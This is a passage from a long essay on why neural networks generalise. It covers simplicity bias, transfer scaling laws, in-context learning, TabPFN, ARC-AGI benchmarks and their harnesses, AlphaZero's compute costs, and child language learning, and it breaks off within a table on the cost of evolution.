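Goldblum and colleagues also measured how much probability GPT-3 gives to number sequences of different complexity. They generated the sequences from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i, where i is the position in the sequence, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest.

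GPT-3 might have learned this from its training text, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training. They had it generate 100,000 binary sequences, each 100 symbols long. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 010101… has a complexity of 2.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
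|---|---|
| Even random choice | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (all three sizes) | about 98.0 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained language models favour simplicity. The difference is less than half a percent, though with so many sequences it is certainly not due to chance. Training accounts for almost all of the preference. Repetition is a crude measure, and the small networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues had a strong bias without training. Still, this test suggests that language models get most of their preference for order from the data, and it gives little reason to think that the untrained network is already suited to most problems.

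### Symmetric shapes in evolution

A similar bias appears in biological evolution, according to *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022). Its main experiment is a simulation in which a genome of bits describes up to 16 kinds of square tile and which edges stick together. The tiles then assemble into a shape. All 13,079,255 shapes made of exactly 16 tiles have the same, highest fitness.

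Selection does not favour any of these shapes over the others, yet the 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the results, more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

Symmetric shapes arise more often because more genomes produce them. A symmetric shape repeats its parts, so it needs fewer instructions and leaves the rest of the genome free to vary. Suppose a genome has 100 bits. If a simple shape depends on 20 of them and a complex shape depends on 50, then 2⁸⁰ genomes produce the simple shape and only 2⁵⁰ produce the complex one. Random mutations will therefore produce the simple shape about a billion times as often.

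Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern in nature. In a database of protein complexes, those that could assemble from few kinds of contact were by far the most common. RNA molecules 30 letters long can fold into about 3 million structures, but only 17,603 appeared in a database of natural RNA, and random sequences predicted fairly well which of these were common. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", a computer model of how bodies develop, but predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find. Johnston and colleagues doubt that their argument holds for traits that depend on many genes.

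The bias toward simplicity does not carry over automatically to evolutionary algorithms, because it comes from the rules that turn a genome into a shape, not from mutation or selection. When an algorithm scores strings of bits directly, as in Wegener's examples, there are no such rules, and any given complicated string is as likely to come up at random as any given simple one. A programmer can add such rules, but has to choose them.

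The simulation also doesn't show that the bias helps evolution find anything useful, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally good. The bias would help if the best solutions tended to be simple. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that they often are, because the physical constraints that define a good solution usually follow simple laws.

### Physics and composition

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, also start from physics. A greyscale image with a million pixels can take 256^1,000,000 forms, yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights can tell cats from dogs. They argue that this works because the processes that produce real data are usually simple. Physical influences tend to be local, the same laws apply everywhere, and the equations often multiply only a few variables together. An arbitrary function of 100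 yes-or-no inputs takes about 10³⁰ numbers to specify, but a sum of terms with at most two inputs each takes only about 5,000.

They then show how cheaply a network can compute such functions. Near a suitable point, any smooth curved activation function behaves partly like a square, and

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv

The difference (u + v)² − (u − v)² equals four times the product of u and v. For u = 2 and v = 3, it is 25 − 1 = 24, which is four times 6. A network with four hidden units can compute this difference, and therefore multiply two numbers, as accurately as desired.

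Depth also affects how many units a network needs. To multiply eight numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. That takes seven multiplications at four units each, or 28 units. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2⁸ = 256 units. For 100 numbers, the deep network needs about 400 units, while the network with one hidden layer needs at least about 10³⁰.

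Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, has developed the idea that useful functions consist of small parts. A function is "compositionally sparse" if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of these simpler functions grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. *Position* (2025) argues that a theory of deep learning must include this property, and proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has it. The proof translates the computer's program into a circuit of small logic gates, each of which is one of the simpler functions.

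This theorem helps explain why a deep network of reasonable size can represent nearly anything people want to compute. But it covers so much that it can't explain what networks can learn. Parity is compositionally sparse, since a computer can work it out by combining two bits at a time, but ordinary training still can't find it. Lin and colleagues say their paper covers what networks can express and how efficiently, not how quickly they learn. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticizes them mainly for this limit. Even if the functions we care about are a tiny share of all functions, we still need to know how networks find the ones that work.

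### When the simple answer is wrong

A bias towards simplicity can also mislead. If every photograph of a cow in a training set was taken in a field, "green background" is a simpler rule than any based on the cow's shape. It fits all the examples but fails on a cow on a beach.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is a general danger. The problems that interest AI researchers took nature millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution is unlikely to be right. The paper therefore proposes a bias against trivial solutions. Its method first trains a small, weak network, then treats anything that network can solve as a possible shortcut.

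How strongly a learner should prefer simple functions may therefore depend on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which Damien Teney and colleagues improved performance on image tasks by building in such a preference. But the paper argues that the preference plays different roles in different kinds of image task. Mingard and colleagues also warn that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find, though they could not make their networks' bias much stronger to test this.

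The cow example shows that among the few fairly simple rules, the simpler one is not reliably the better one. It doesn't refute the general argument, because a rule that works on beaches as well as in fields may still be simple compared with most possible rules.

### Short descriptions that are hard to find

Ciphers are a more serious problem for the argument from simplicity. Many rely on a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret key into a long sequence of bits that looks random. The cipher encrypts a message by combining it with this sequence, so anyone who learned to predict the sequence could read the message.

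Suppose the key has 128 bits and the sequence has a million. The program and the key together are a very short description of the sequence, and the program runs quickly. But there are 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. As with the silent lock, a searcher can't tell when a key is nearly correct.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this precise by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator is almost completely random and contains almost no learnable structure. The result depends on the existence of such generators, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

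Kolmogorov complexity is therefore the wrong measure of whether a problem suits these methods. It doesn't account for the work needed to find the short description, and it rates a cipher's output as being as simple as many things that networks learn easily. The experiments on random weights used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, which would rate the same output as complex because it has no visible patterns. The networks in those experiments favour outputs with visible patterns, which are a narrower class than everything a short program can produce.

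Ciphers are an extreme case, because people design them to leave no clues. The regularities in images, text and tables are usually much easier to find. A shared bias towards these regularities is a good explanation of why one kind of network can make accurate predictions about so many subjects, but a weaker explanation of how training finds the regularities with a manageable amount of computation. That depends on whether partly correct solutions score better than wrong ones, and a problem can have a short, useful answer even when no partly correct solution scores better.

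## Whether training on some problems makes others cheaper

Earlier training can help when a new problem provides few clues. For example, a network that has learned to predict English may need fewer examples to learn a programming language. Researchers call it transfer when earlier training reduces the data or computation a new task requires. Transfer is the most direct test of generality, because researchers can give the same new task to a trained network and an untrained one and compare what each needs to reach the same result.

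### How much data earlier training saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made this comparison at OpenAI. They trained some transformers only on programs in the language Python, and others first on ordinary text and then on Python. They then worked out how much extra Python a network of the first kind would have needed to match one of the second kind. When Python is scarce, this amount, the "effective data transferred", is roughly

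D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python the pre-trained network receives, N is its number of weights, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Suppose a network with 40 million weights trains on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. By the formula, the text was worth 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million, characters of Python, which is about 475 times as much as the network received. A graph in the paper shows about 1,000 times for the same case, so the formula is only a rough guide. The ratio shrinks as the network gets more Python. With 3 million characters, the formula gives a ratio of 72.

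Pre-training on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages raises the factor in the first example to about 1,800. One would expect this increase if transfer depends on how closely the old data resemble the new.

The text might have contained some Python, in which case the networks had already practised the new task. Before any deliberate training on Python, the larger networks did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether hidden Python explained the benefit, Hernandez and colleagues mixed that much Python into the text. This multiplied the effective amount of data by 4.5. It would only have doubled the amount if hidden Python had been the explanation, so most of the original benefit must have come from text that was not Python.

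Earlier training can also do harm. When Python was plentiful, small networks trained on text first ended up worse than small networks trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of that size needs to come close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", and they did not investigate whether better settings would have prevented it.

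They tested only one new task, and their comparison leaves out the cost of the original training. Later work suggests that the benefit has a limit. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a language model with 2.8 billion weights:

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pre-training data, f is the amount of data from the new task, and E is the loss that no training can remove. More pre-training shrinks the first term in the brackets but not G, the "transfer gap". If the first term is 3 and G is 1, unlimited pre-training would reduce their sum from 4 to 1, and after that only data from the new task would help. The paper says that another formula might fit better.

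In medicine, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) finds that pre-training reduced the data needed on all six tasks it tested, which use recordings of the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiograms). Pre-training helped most on tasks close to the original one, reading adult electrocardiograms, and the paper reports limited transfer to detecting structural heart disease. Its evidence for the limited transfer is a small exponent, 0.42, on the amount of new data. But Hernandez and colleagues take a small exponent as a sign that two kinds of data are close, because the amount of data saved then depends less on the amount of new data. The exponent alone also can't show how much data pre-training saved, because that depends on the constant k too.

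Better pre-training doesn't reliably improve transfer either. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the loss of networks trained on written descriptions of molecules fell steadily as the networks and the dataset grew, but in some settings a lower loss did not predict better results on new tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on language models and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. These results weaken arguments like Gwern's, which start from the smooth fall in loss, but they do not show that larger models fail to improve.

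### Learning from examples in the prompt

As GPT-3 showed, a language model can pick up a task from examples in its input, or prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt contains "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", a language model will probably continue with "maison". The examples change the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the prompt. A transformer's attention mechanism lets each position draw on earlier ones, so the first two pairs can influence how the network handles "house". The learning lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

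Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much such examples help. For a network of GPT-3's size that has trained on text, they put the starting advantage at 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples multiplies this by 300^0.18, or about 2.8. They call the estimate speculative, because it goes far beyond the sizes they tested and treats examples in the prompt as if they were training data.

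A network can learn from its input even when its weights are fixed. Suppose a program simulates millions of coins, with every bias equally likely, and trains a network to predict each coin's next flip from the previous ones. The network that makes the smallest errors will follow Laplace's rule, although nobody wrote the rule into it. After training, it can estimate a real coin's bias from a list of flips in its input. But if all the simulated coins had been fair, the network would have learned to answer 50% whatever flips it was given.

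TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same idea to tables. Its task is to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will default. The training works as follows:

1. A program draws a random causal model, in which some made-up variables influence others.
2. It uses the model to generate a table and hides some of the answers.
3. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden answers.
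4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the program moves on to a new table.

According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), the developers trained the network on about 130 million synthetic tables. For a real table, the user inputs the rows with known answers together with a row whose answer is unknown, and the network predicts that answer in a single forward pass, without any training on the new table.

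The usual competitors are ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, which have to be trained on each table. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) still describes them as the dominant baseline for tables, and describes the original TabPFN as competitive. Grinsztajn, who examined in a 2022 paper why tree methods still outperformed deep learning, is the first author of the paper on TabPFN-2.5, a successor to TabPFN.

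TabPFN is mainly suited to tables with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026), which uses it to study how quickly atomic nuclei decay. Larger tables require a lot of computation because the network processes the known rows whenever it makes a prediction. *TabICLv2* (2026) gives the computation for one common design as proportional to n²m + nm², for n rows and m columns. With 20 columns, going from 1,000 rows to 10,000 multiplies the computation by almost 100. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes this more generally as a shift of computation from training to prediction.

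The same paper describes how TabPFN, a network trained to fill in missing answers in one column, can also generate synthetic data. It produces entire new rows by predicting each column from those already filled in.

If the trained network counts as the knowledge base, TabPFN is good evidence against Yudkowsky's verdict, at least for tables. A table about loans and a table about atomic nuclei share almost nothing but their layout, and the same weights can help with both. But as with the coins, success depends on the training data. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces a newer set of table networks, explains that such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the synthetic ones it was trained on.

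Synthetic tables may not resemble the real ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes from a review of the field that no single generator of synthetic tables is likely to cover all real ones. It cites a version of TabPFN that improved at classification after further training on real tables, with no change to its design, so the synthetic tables must have missed something useful. *TabICLv2* reports that language models, which have a much wider range, do worse on tables than these specialised networks when there is enough data to learn from.

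### What practice at mathematics does for other tasks

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. GRPO, one widely used method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25 before any rescaling. Training then makes the steps of the better attempts more likely. Although nothing in this procedure is specific to mathematics, the skill it produces might still be.

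*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics improved steadily on mathematics problems outside the training set, from school exercises to competition questions. The same models improved only marginally on programming and science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles, and the paper suggests that intensive training on mathematics may have damaged other kinds of reasoning.

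*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found no such damage. It tested two small models, with about 3 and 4 billion weights, on general reasoning and programming after they had trained on mathematics. Their scores held steady or rose slightly under every reinforcement learning method compared. The two results are compatible because they come from different models and tests, but neither shows a large gain outside mathematics.

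Transfer seems strongest between similar subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains carried over between mathematics and programming, but found little evidence that they carried over to less structured subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six fields and found that mathematics, programming and science benefited from training on other fields, especially on their easier problems, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly from training on their own problems.

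The paper has a plausible explanation. The models had already learned a lot about mathematics, programming and science during pre-training, and reinforcement learning on almost anything helped them use it. On this account, part of what looks like transfer between subjects is better access to knowledge the model already had. A gain in mathematics after training on logic puzzles would then be weak evidence that logic teaches mathematics. Training on a mixture of all six fields worked well, with little interference between them, so a developer who wants breadth can train a model on many subjects at once. But that doesn't show that learning one subject reduces the training needed for the others.

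The training method also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement were much better at keeping or extending their other abilities. Those that learned by imitation often lost abilities outside mathematics, an effect called "catastrophic forgetting". One possible reason is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers, which changes the model less than training it to imitate someone else's.

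Most of these measurements date from 2025, before the strongest current models were released. They show that transfer can be negligible or negative even in broad models, which is a reason not to infer transfer from breadth alone.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In 2017, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, and proposed a way to measure it. The measure takes into account how much the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had already encountered.

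Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach the same skill at the same 50 games, but one practises for 100 rounds per game and the other for 100,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition. If programmers had written the winning strategies into a third system, its skill would not count towards its intelligence. Chollet wanted to prevent developers from getting high scores through unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

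His measure treats pre-training differently from the measure of Hernandez and colleagues, who took it as given. Their networks were pre-trained on 24 billion characters of text, which in the worked example reduced the amount of Python needed by 142 million characters. If that text counts as experience, pre-training is worthwhile only when it helps with many other tasks as well.

Chollet's definition does not mention computation. A system that needs three examples and then a year of calculation can score well, though Yudkowsky would have considered it hardly general at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. It accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is.

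Chollet's ARC tests put the idea into practice. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to reflect a shape or fill in a hole. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By the following July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a large pre-trained model, had reached 90.4%. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights and no pre-training. These networks improve their answers to each puzzle by repeated trial and correction, so success on ARC is not by itself proof of transfer.

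### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score depends on both whether the player wins and how many actions it takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score for each level on the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

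When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, a revision of ARC Prize's paper put the best result at 0.50%. A little later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

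ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
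| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra used shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to make room for new moves.

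Both columns use the same weights and the same games, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier work the model can still use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. Most likely, the model could usually work out the rules of a game but lost part of what it had worked out when its notes were incomplete. Learning in the prompt is fragile because anything that drops out of the input has to be learned again.

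OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with reasoning preserved and old context condensed, and 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's own title, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), implies a smaller increase, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

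Chollet thought such settings were fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all users. He ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, and an experiment with Duke University illustrates why. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they did not. The designers had supplied the skill for the first game, and it did not transfer to the second.

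The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher figure is more informative about whether a trained system can learn a new game, because a system's memory is as much a part of it as its weights. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because the two figures come from different harnesses.

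With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even when AI systems could win the games. By Chollet's criterion of experience, people no longer have that advantage on this test. But Astra's runs cost thousands of dollars, whereas ARC Prize puts the cost of the electricity equivalent of a human brain's work at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

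It is harder to tell how much of this is general ability and how much is practice at similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later.

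ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. The games have a limited format and, unlike most of life, fixed rules and definite goals. They are also still difficult for systems with modest resources. In November 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reported a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. That system ran for up to nine hours on a single graphics processor without an internet connection, so its score is not directly comparable with Astra's.

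### When all the scores rise together

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, and psychologists summarise the correlation with a common factor, g. The same calculation gives each AI model a single number that predicts many of its scores. That number may not measure general intelligence, even though it resembles g.

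Suppose three models are tested on programming, law and chess.

| Model | Programming | Law | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Third | 80 | 85 | 90 |

One factor accounts for almost all the variation in this table, and someone who knows a similar model's programming score could guess its law and chess scores fairly well. But the same pattern could appear if each "model" were three separate networks, one for each subject, from a company that increased all three budgets every year. Training in law would then never have helped with chess. A common factor shows that abilities rise together across a particular group of models, but not whether learning one thing reduced the training needed for another.

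The factor also depends on which tests go into it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists some results for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, ahead of Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini came first with 53.9% and Astra last with 41.4%. All three models are strong, but a single number for each would not predict which does best on which test.

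On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. Astra's small deficit in programming did not predict such a large gap. Anthropic presents Fable's skill with robots as extending to tasks it was never explicitly trained on. That would be impressive transfer, but Fable may still have had a lot of practice on related tasks. To find out how much the rest of its training contributed, Anthropic would have to compare Fable with a model that lacked that training, as Hernandez and colleagues did with Python.

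## What the learning itself costs

Earlier training can reduce the computation a new task needs, but the training itself also takes computation. Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed in 2002 that generic methods use a great deal of computation. They did not settle whether computation used for learning, before a problem arrives, should count against a method's generality. Chess is a useful case for examining this question because Yudkowsky used Kasparov and Deep Blue to contrast knowledge with search, and later programs turned search into knowledge using an amount of computation we can work out.

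### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, worked much like Deep Blue. People chose what it should look for in a position, such as a safe king or a sound pawn structure, and a fast search did the rest. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, a network with random weights and a general search procedure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned:

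1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it simulates 800 continuations, and the network suggests which moves to try and estimates who is winning.
2. The search settles on the moves that look best after all the simulations.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's suggestions come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the final results.
4. The adjusted network guides the next games.

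The network thus learns to suggest at once what previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from there.

In the preprint, AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The full 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives 60,000 and 60 million. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

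This is the pattern Yudkowsky saw in Kasparov, with knowledge taking the place of search. But counting positions is as misleading a measure of computation here as it was in 1997. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists 1.77 billion operations for one evaluation by AlphaZero's network. If the match version was about that size, AlphaZero used some 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 9,000 times as many as Deep Blue by IBM's incomplete count, even though it examined far fewer positions.

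AlphaZero's training took nine hours and 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and a few dozen newer ones to adjust the weights. Each move took 40 milliseconds. If every chip was playing all the time, they made about 4 billion moves and examined 3.2 trillion positions. The machine AlphaZero used in the match, which had four TPUs, would have needed 15 months to examine that many. Stockfish would need 15 hours, though it does much less work on each position.

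A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, or one for every 400 of AlphaZero's.

### Chess without search

A network can also play chess well without searching during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games played online and had a later version of Stockfish evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score.

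The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Few of its test puzzles began from a position in the training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. It takes 57 milliseconds a move on average, whereas Stockfish takes 1,525 when it evaluates every legal move, as it did for the training data.

The network played worse than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which the weaker player can expect roughly 9% of the points. It also made aimless moves in won positions, because it rated many moves as equally good and did not follow a plan from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a win probability above 99%.

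Stockfish had already done the search when it produced the training data. Those 15.3 billion evaluations took 8,864 days of computing time, or about 24 years on one machine. That total excludes the work that went into Stockfish itself. This version contains a small network of its own, trained on the judgments of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb, and nobody has added up the years of work behind those rules.

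Monroe and Chalmers built a network that does as well on the same puzzles and plays slightly better, using 12.8 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion. Part of the reduction comes from a design suited to chess, which lets the network learn that two squares on the same diagonal can matter to each other however far apart they are. But generating its training data took a lot of computation. The data came from 500 million games of self-play, with roughly 200 positions per game and a search of 600 positions per move, or about 60 trillion positions in all. The games were left over from an earlier project, so one could argue that Monroe and Chalmers needed no extra computation to generate them.

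### When the training pays for itself

If training costs T, and a move costs s₀ without the training and s₁ with it, the training has paid for itself after

N = T/(s₀ − s₁)

moves. To apply this to AlphaZero, suppose that a second on its machine costs the same as a second on Stockfish's, and treat the 5,000 chips as 1,250 machines with four chips each. Nine hours then come to 40.5 million machine-seconds. The match rules allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, which is 195 seconds a move if each side makes 60 moves. AlphaZero won with a tenth of that, so it saved about 175 seconds a move.

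| | Cost of learning (machine-seconds) | Saving per move | Moves to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, long games | 40.5 million | 175.5 seconds | 231,000 |
| AlphaZero, if Stockfish has one second a move | 40.5 million | 0.9 seconds | 45 million |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 766 million | 1.47 seconds | 522 million |

In long games, AlphaZero breaks even after about 3,850 games, fewer than four matches of the length it played. The second row assumes that a tenth of the time is still enough in very fast games. This assumption is probably too generous, because AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

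The last row counts only Stockfish's evaluations, not the training itself, which used 128 TPUs for a length of time that Ruoss and colleagues do not give. To offset those evaluations, the network must make about as many moves as there were positions in its training data, because evaluating all the legal moves in one position takes Stockfish about as much computation as choosing one move.

Even the figure of 522 million moves favors the network, because nobody would normally use Stockfish this way. When Stockfish can divide 1.5 seconds freely among the possible moves, its rating rises to 2935. It could presumably match the network's 2299 in a small fraction of that time, and if it needs less than 57 milliseconds, the network never saves enough computation to make up for its training. Ruoss and colleagues call their own models impractical in terms of speed. They wanted to find out whether a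 network could absorb the results of a search, not to save computation.

In the same game, training may need a few hundred thousand moves or more to save as much computation as it used, or it may never do so. Training is worthwhile when it replaces a long search and the same kind of problem comes up very often.

### A child's words and a model's

Language is a harder test for neural networks, because people learn it from so little data. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child receives less than 100 million words of input and that a large language model typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. At 20,000 words a day, a child would take nearly 14 years to hear 100 million words and 137,000 years to hear a trillion, the top of that range.

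In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to close this gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that one track limits training to fewer than 10 million words and another to fewer than 100 million, and that the tests focus on grammar. Warstadt and colleagues drew their recommendations from more than 30 entries in the first round. They also reported that large models did worse than people on many tests. That is less certain now that stronger models have been released, but the retrospective says that current models still typically train on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times what a child hears.

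Comparing word counts leaves out much of what a child learns from and much of what a model learns. The child also sees, touches and moves things, and gets answers from other people. The model uses its trillions of words to learn law, medicine and programming as well as grammar.

The gap may disappear if we count computation instead of words. Yudkowsky's chapter gives the brain an upper limit of 2 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second, which adds up to about 10²⁵ over 20 years. A thousandth of that rate would give about 10²². GPT-3's training took 3 × 10²³ operations, which lies between the two. This suggests that the network's main disadvantage is that it needs far more data. It doesn't show whether the brain or the network uses less computation, because a synaptic event isn't the same thing as an operation.

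The largest omission is the brain evolution gave the child, which is ready to learn language before the child hears any words. An untrained network has almost nothing like it. Whatever evolution supplied has to fit in the genome, which holds far less information than GPT-3's weights, so it is more likely to be a good way of learning than a large store of facts. Even if it is small, evolution may have needed a very long search to find it, as with the combination of the lock with ten silent dials.

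### The bill for natural evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to price that search. They were examining an argument that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could do the same by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Their estimate counts the nervous systems that such a program might have to simulate:

| Quantity | Estimate |
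|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
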